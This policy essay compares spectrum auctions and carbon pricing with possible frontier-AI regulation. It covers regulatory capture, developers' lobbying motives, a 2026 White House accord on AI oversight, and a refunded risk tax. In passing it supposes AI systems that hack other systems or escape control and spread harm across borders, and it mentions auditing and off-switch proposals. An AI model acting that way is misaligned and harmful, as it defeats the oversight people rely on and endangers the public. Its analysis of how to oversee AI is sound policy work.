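The economist Ronald Coase proposed in 1959 that the government sell the right to use radio frequencies. When he explained this to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke. The FCC kept giving licences away, first after long hearings and later by lottery. In 1989 the winners of a lottery for mobile phone service on Cape Cod sold their licence for about $41 million.

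Congress finally authorised spectrum auctions in a 1993 budget law because the revenue would reduce the deficit. Coase had argued for selling licences to the highest bidder, but the FCC still needed auction rules. New Zealand had held auctions in which the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, a design that was sound in theory. Because there were few bidders and no minimum price, one company paid NZ$6 after bidding NZ$100,000.

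Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee designed a better auction for the FCC. It put all the licences on sale at once, over many rounds, and closed only when nobody wanted to raise any bid. A company that needed licences for both Chicago and Detroit could watch both prices and switch to other licences if one rose too far. Bidders who stopped bidding lost the right to bid later, so they couldn't hold back their bids until the end.

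The FCC's first big auction of mobile phone licences, in 1994–95, raised about $7 billion, and the total since then is well over $200 billion. The FCC could easily measure what it sold, because each licence covers a defined frequency band in a defined area and bids are in dollars.

Companies adapted to the auction rules. U S West wanted a rival to stop bidding against it for lot 378, which was Rochester, Minnesota, so it outbid the rival in Iowa with offers that ended in 378. The FCC then restricted the amounts that people could bid. A political favour led to a more expensive mistake. Congress wanted small businesses to have a chance, so the FCC let them pay in instalments. These bidders were judgment-proof, meaning they had too few assets to cover what they would owe, so they could bid high with little to lose. They bid some $10 billion in 1996, several of the biggest winners went bankrupt,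 and litigation over who owned the licences lasted for years.

Spectrum auctions make money for the government, yet Congress let the FCC's power to hold them lapse in March 2023 and did not restore it until July 2025.

### Carbon dioxide

Economists agree on carbon pricing more than on almost anything else. In 2019 more than 3,500 American economists, including 27 Nobel laureates, called for a carbon tax with the revenue returned to citizens. But the United States has no national carbon price. The House passed a bill to create an emissions trading system in 2009 by 219 votes to 212, and the Senate gave up on it a year later. Schmalensee and Stavins find it ironic that conservatives defeated the bill by calling it "cap-and-tax" when Republican presidents had championed emissions trading for 20 years.

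Europe got further by choosing a design it could pass. An earlier proposal for a carbon tax failed because tax measures need the consent of every member state. An emissions trading system needed only a qualified majority, and it began in 2005. Operators calculate their emissions mostly from the fuel they burn, and accredited verifiers check the figures. Operators without enough allowances to cover their emissions owe €100 for each tonne they are short. They hire the verifiers themselves, an arrangement that failed badly in Gujarat, but the fuel bills behind their figures are hard to fake.

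At first, member states set their own emissions limits without reliable data and handed out too many allowances. When the first verified emissions figures came out in 2006, the price collapsed, and by the end of 2007 an allowance was almost worthless. The price stayed low for most of the next decade, until the EU began to withdraw the surplus. In 2023 the price briefly passed €100. By 2024 the power stations and factories in the system emitted about half as much as in 2005, though this was partly due to subsidies for wind and solar power.

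Elsewhere, carbon prices have proved easy to repeal. Australia's lasted from 2012 to 2014. Canada ended its charge on consumers in 2025. Most Canadian households were getting more in rebates than the charge cost them directly, but people noticed the price of petrol and not the rebate.

### What frontier AI has and lacks

| | Sulphur dioxide | Spectrum | Carbon in Europe | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
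| What someone can measure | Tons at the chimney | Licences and bids | Tonnes, from fuel burned | Computing power, but not danger |
| Who enforces | EPA, with a fixed fine | FCC, which can withhold a licence | National authorities, with a fixed fine | European Commission; in the US, mostly states with small fines |
| Organised winners | Utilities, some coal producers | The Treasury, phone companies | Industries with free allowances | Auditors, insurers, perhaps careful developers |
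| How officials found mistakes | Health research | Defaults, odd bids | A price collapse | Incidents, if developers report them |

AI differs most in *measurement*. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from, so a government can count tonnes and let companies trade permits to emit them. Computing power is nearly as easy to count, but a market in permits for it, like a tax on it, would give developers a reason to use fewer chips but not to use them more safely. For the example firm, a regulator would need to measure a fall in risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and no instrument can do that.

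*Enforcement* looks more promising. There are only a few frontier developers and their data centres are enormous, so an agency with legal powers would have far fewer sites to watch than the roughly 3,200 generating units in the sulphur programme. No American agency has those powers. The example firm's owners are $2.5 billion a year better off if they skip the safety measure. The sulphur fine was more than seven times what a plant saved by not buying an allowance, and a penalty in the same proportion to the owners' gain would cost the firm about $18 billion a year.

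All three older policies contained serious errors, but officials could see them and the harm was survivable. In Europe, an overly generous limit made allowances cheap for a few years. An AI law with the wrong threshold might seem to work perfectly until a catastrophe, so there must be some way to correct it before then. One precaution, suggested by the sulphur law, is to let the regulator change the numbers without going back to Congress.

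### Why industries often get the rules they want

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. Companies have good reason to seek a government's help because it can keep out competitors, hand out money or fix prices. For example, Stigler found that in the 1930s American states tended to set tighter weight limits for trucks where trucks threatened the railways more. People now call this regulatory capture, although the phrase never appears in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

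His explanation relies on a point from Mancur Olson, which ProMarket (2021) summarises: a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. The example firm's safety measure is worth $4.5 billion a year to people other than its owners. Divided equally among all Americans, that would be about $13 each. Hardly anyone will study a bill or write to a senator for $13 a year. A law requiring the measure would cost the owners $2.5 billion a year, and they could hire many lobbyists for a fraction of that.

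*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions, and a decision on chip exports may be an early example of capture. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell a type of advanced chip to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. That doesn't prove the decision was wrong, but no opponent of the sales had as much money at stake.

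Stigler's claim is too strong as a general law. The sulphur programme gave utilities free allowances and favoured coal producers, yet its benefits were still many times its cost. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, has defended a milder version, in which a rule can protect the public and favour large firms at the same time. Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, gives his examples. Big companies can more easily afford the high cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close.

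Ball has a different worry about a central AI regulator. He thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, but that many other groups would try to use the regulator to do so. Lawyers or doctors, for example, might seek a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work, which would protect their incomes without reducing the risk of catastrophe. This is a good reason to give a regulator a narrow remit, but not to do without one.

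### Why developers ask for regulation

The leading developers have repeatedly asked for regulation, and there are at least three explanations: they want to keep new competitors out, they want to bind existing rivals so that they can be careful without falling behind them, or they are frightened of what they are building.

The first explanation dates from 2023, when *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* noted that the heads of Google and OpenAI were asking for rules, and that compliance has large fixed costs. Such costs weigh more on smaller companies: a $50 million audit would take 5% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in sales, but 0.1% at one with $50 billion. The paper reports that some analysts think Google liked Europe's privacy law for this reason. It also found that Google and Microsoft had lobbied the EU to regulate the companies that build on general-purpose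 models instead of the companies that make them, which is hard to explain as concern about the models.

The newsletter AI Central makes a more recent version of the charge. In one week of September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse, and Amodei called for a slower pace. The newsletter notes that everyone cited the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test with safety systems switched off. It argues that the proposed remedies wouldn't fix that engineering failure but would burden smaller competitors.

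The first half of this argument isn't convincing, because an evaluator inside OpenAI could have asked why test agents could reach the internet. AI Central also claims that developers of open-weight models have no central organisation for an evaluator to join, but companies such as Meta have released such models too. The point about costs is better, though it depends on whom a law covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Start-ups below that threshold would have no obligations under the Act, and any above it would already be spending heavily on chips.

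The race models predict that firms will want to bind their rivals. But the example firm's owners lose $2.5 billion a year on the measure even when a rule binds everyone, so they wouldn't ask for the rule on financial grounds alone. The rule becomes attractive if the firm's managers intend to adopt the measure anyway, because it saves the owners the extra $10 billion a year that acting alone would cost them. So the second motive is usually enough only when combined with some of the third, or when customers or courts already push the firm to be careful.

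Another, less flattering motive is to get a mild law passed before a strict one. All four motives would produce the same speeches but different lobbying.

| Motive | What the developer should support | What it should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Keep entrants out | High fixed costs, low thresholds | Exemptions for small firms |
| Bind rivals | Strict, equal enforcement on every close competitor | Rules that rivals can evade |
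| Prevent a catastrophe | Rules that cost it more than its rivals, and some costly steps on its own | Loopholes that it could use itself |
| Head off stricter rules | A weak national law that overrides state laws | A national minimum that states can exceed |

Proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act are about to test the last row. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. If the row is right, companies that wanted a strong common rule will still support the bill, while those that mainly wanted to avoid state laws will lose interest. The new text isn't out yet. Trahan's Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

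The bills now in Congress mostly exempt small developers, so on the evidence so far, keeping out entrants is the weakest explanation for them. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is consistent with a company that wants its rivals bound too. It doesn't show that its leaders are insincere, since a sincere person might also think that pausing alone was pointless. Legislators may not need to establish sincerity, which is hard to do from outside. The economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed bars on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws brought them customers. A legislator can accept support from both kinds of backer, as long as those who stand to profit don't write the clauses.

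### The White House Accord

The companies did largely write the standards in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, or rather they have agreed to write them later. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

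- controls that monitor what its models can do, particularly with cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks independently
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories concede that it "may make sense to codify" the steps in law one day. A company that falsely claimed in public to comply might face a case for deceiving consumers, but the promises are vague enough that the deception would be hard to prove.

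Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter requirements, but an auditor hired this way would have the same conflict of interest that made Gujarat's auditors unreliable.

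After the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Officials met all six companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

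So the auditors may start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and those standards will be internal. The dates still improve on the original text, because by February anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. The accord could make a later law easier to pass, since companies that already employ auditors will have less reason to fight a requirement to do so, but it could just as easily give Congress an excuse to wait.

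### Would developers move elsewhere?

Industry groups warn that strict rules will drive business away. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at a debate in December that some services might withdraw from states where it was too hard to comply (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

European manufacturers said much the same about carbon pricing, and studies of its early years found little sign that production had moved. This is only mildly reassuring, because the carbon price was low and the most exposed industries had free allowances. AI developers can move some work more easily than steelmakers, since a model trained in one country can serve customers in another. But they still need huge quantities of chips and electricity, and the United States controls exports of the best chips, though those controls have gaps.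 Until a new rule in November 2026, Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China.

A developer can escape a limit on training by training abroad, but moving won't free it from a condition on sales to customers it still wants. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

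Suppose the example firm makes $50 billion a year in profit. Its owners lose $2.5 billion by adopting the safety measure, so they would adopt it to keep a market that supplies more than 5% of their profit but would abandon a smaller one. In a race, where the measure costs them $12.5 billion, the market would have to supply more than 25%. Few countries could reach that share alone, but a large coalition perhaps could.

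A coalition has to hold together, however, and each member would be tempted to exempt a company that promised to build a data centre there. The American government might also retaliate. In 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought unfair to American companies. And if a developer does withdraw, the coalition loses the product but is still in danger, because an engineered virus or an AI system that has escaped control can reach countries that banned the model. Exclusion therefore works well against harms to customers, but it helps prevent a catastrophe only if the threat of it makes developers comply.

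The same fact weakens the argument that a country should avoid safety rules in order to stay ahead of a rival. A lead may bring military and economic advantages, but it doesn't protect a country from its own accidents. But a rule that slows American developers while Chinese ones continue could still raise total risk if the Chinese developers are less careful. That is a reason to prefer precautions that slow development only slightly until other countries agree to something stricter.

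### Is the problem political will?

A sceptic could say that this design work is irrelevant because what matters is whether politicians want to act. Economists had an excellent design for cutting carbon emissions, and Congress didn't pass it.

Political will to regulate AI has grown. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote in November, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Democrats won both houses. In 2025 the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In Utah, a Republican's AI safety bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's author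 then beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

But the poll question asked about AI and data centres together, and a voter who is angry about her electricity bill may not care how long a developer tests its models. A majority isn't enough either, because Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules, and the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. The bills Crowell & Moring list include a ban on superintelligence, a compulsory off switch and new rights to sue over hacking by AI agents, but none of the safety proposals is a charge on risk.

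Political will depends partly on a law's design, because the design determines who gains and who loses, and therefore who supports the law. A design can't create support from nothing, but it can win over some opponents. Free allowances gave utilities a stake in the sulphur market, and auctions gave the Treasury one. American carbon bills offered coal states mostly losses, even with free allowances, and Canada's experience shows that gains don't help if the people who receive them don't notice.

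A Pigouvian tax on frontier AI is hard to enact and keep in force, because every developer pays and each member of the public saves only $13. Sweden found a way around this problem in its charge on nitrogen oxide emissions. Since 1992 it has charged power and heating plants for what they emit and returned the money to them according to how much energy they produce, so cleaner plants profit at the expense of dirtier ones.

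Suppose five developers like the example firm each owe $9 billion a year in tax, or $4.5 billion if they adopt the safety measure, and the government returns the revenue in equal shares. If two have adopted it, the government collects $36 billion and pays each firm $7.2 billion. The two that adopted it receive $2.7 billion more than they pay, and the other three lose $1.8 billion each. A firm that adopts the measure cuts its own tax by $4.5 billion and its refund by only $0.9 billion. The lower risk is worth another $0.5 billion to its owners, so the firm gains $4.1 billion from a measure that costs $3 billion.

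In a race, the tax would have to exceed $31 billion per firm, and no legislature would dare to impose that if the government kept the money. If the money is refunded to the developers, they pay nothing as a group, and the careful ones have a reason to lobby for the tax and to defend it afterwards. The public gets more safety but no revenue, and the developers no longer pay for the danger that remains. Someone also still has to measure which firms are careful, and the careless ones would have $1.8 billion a year to spend on disputing the results.
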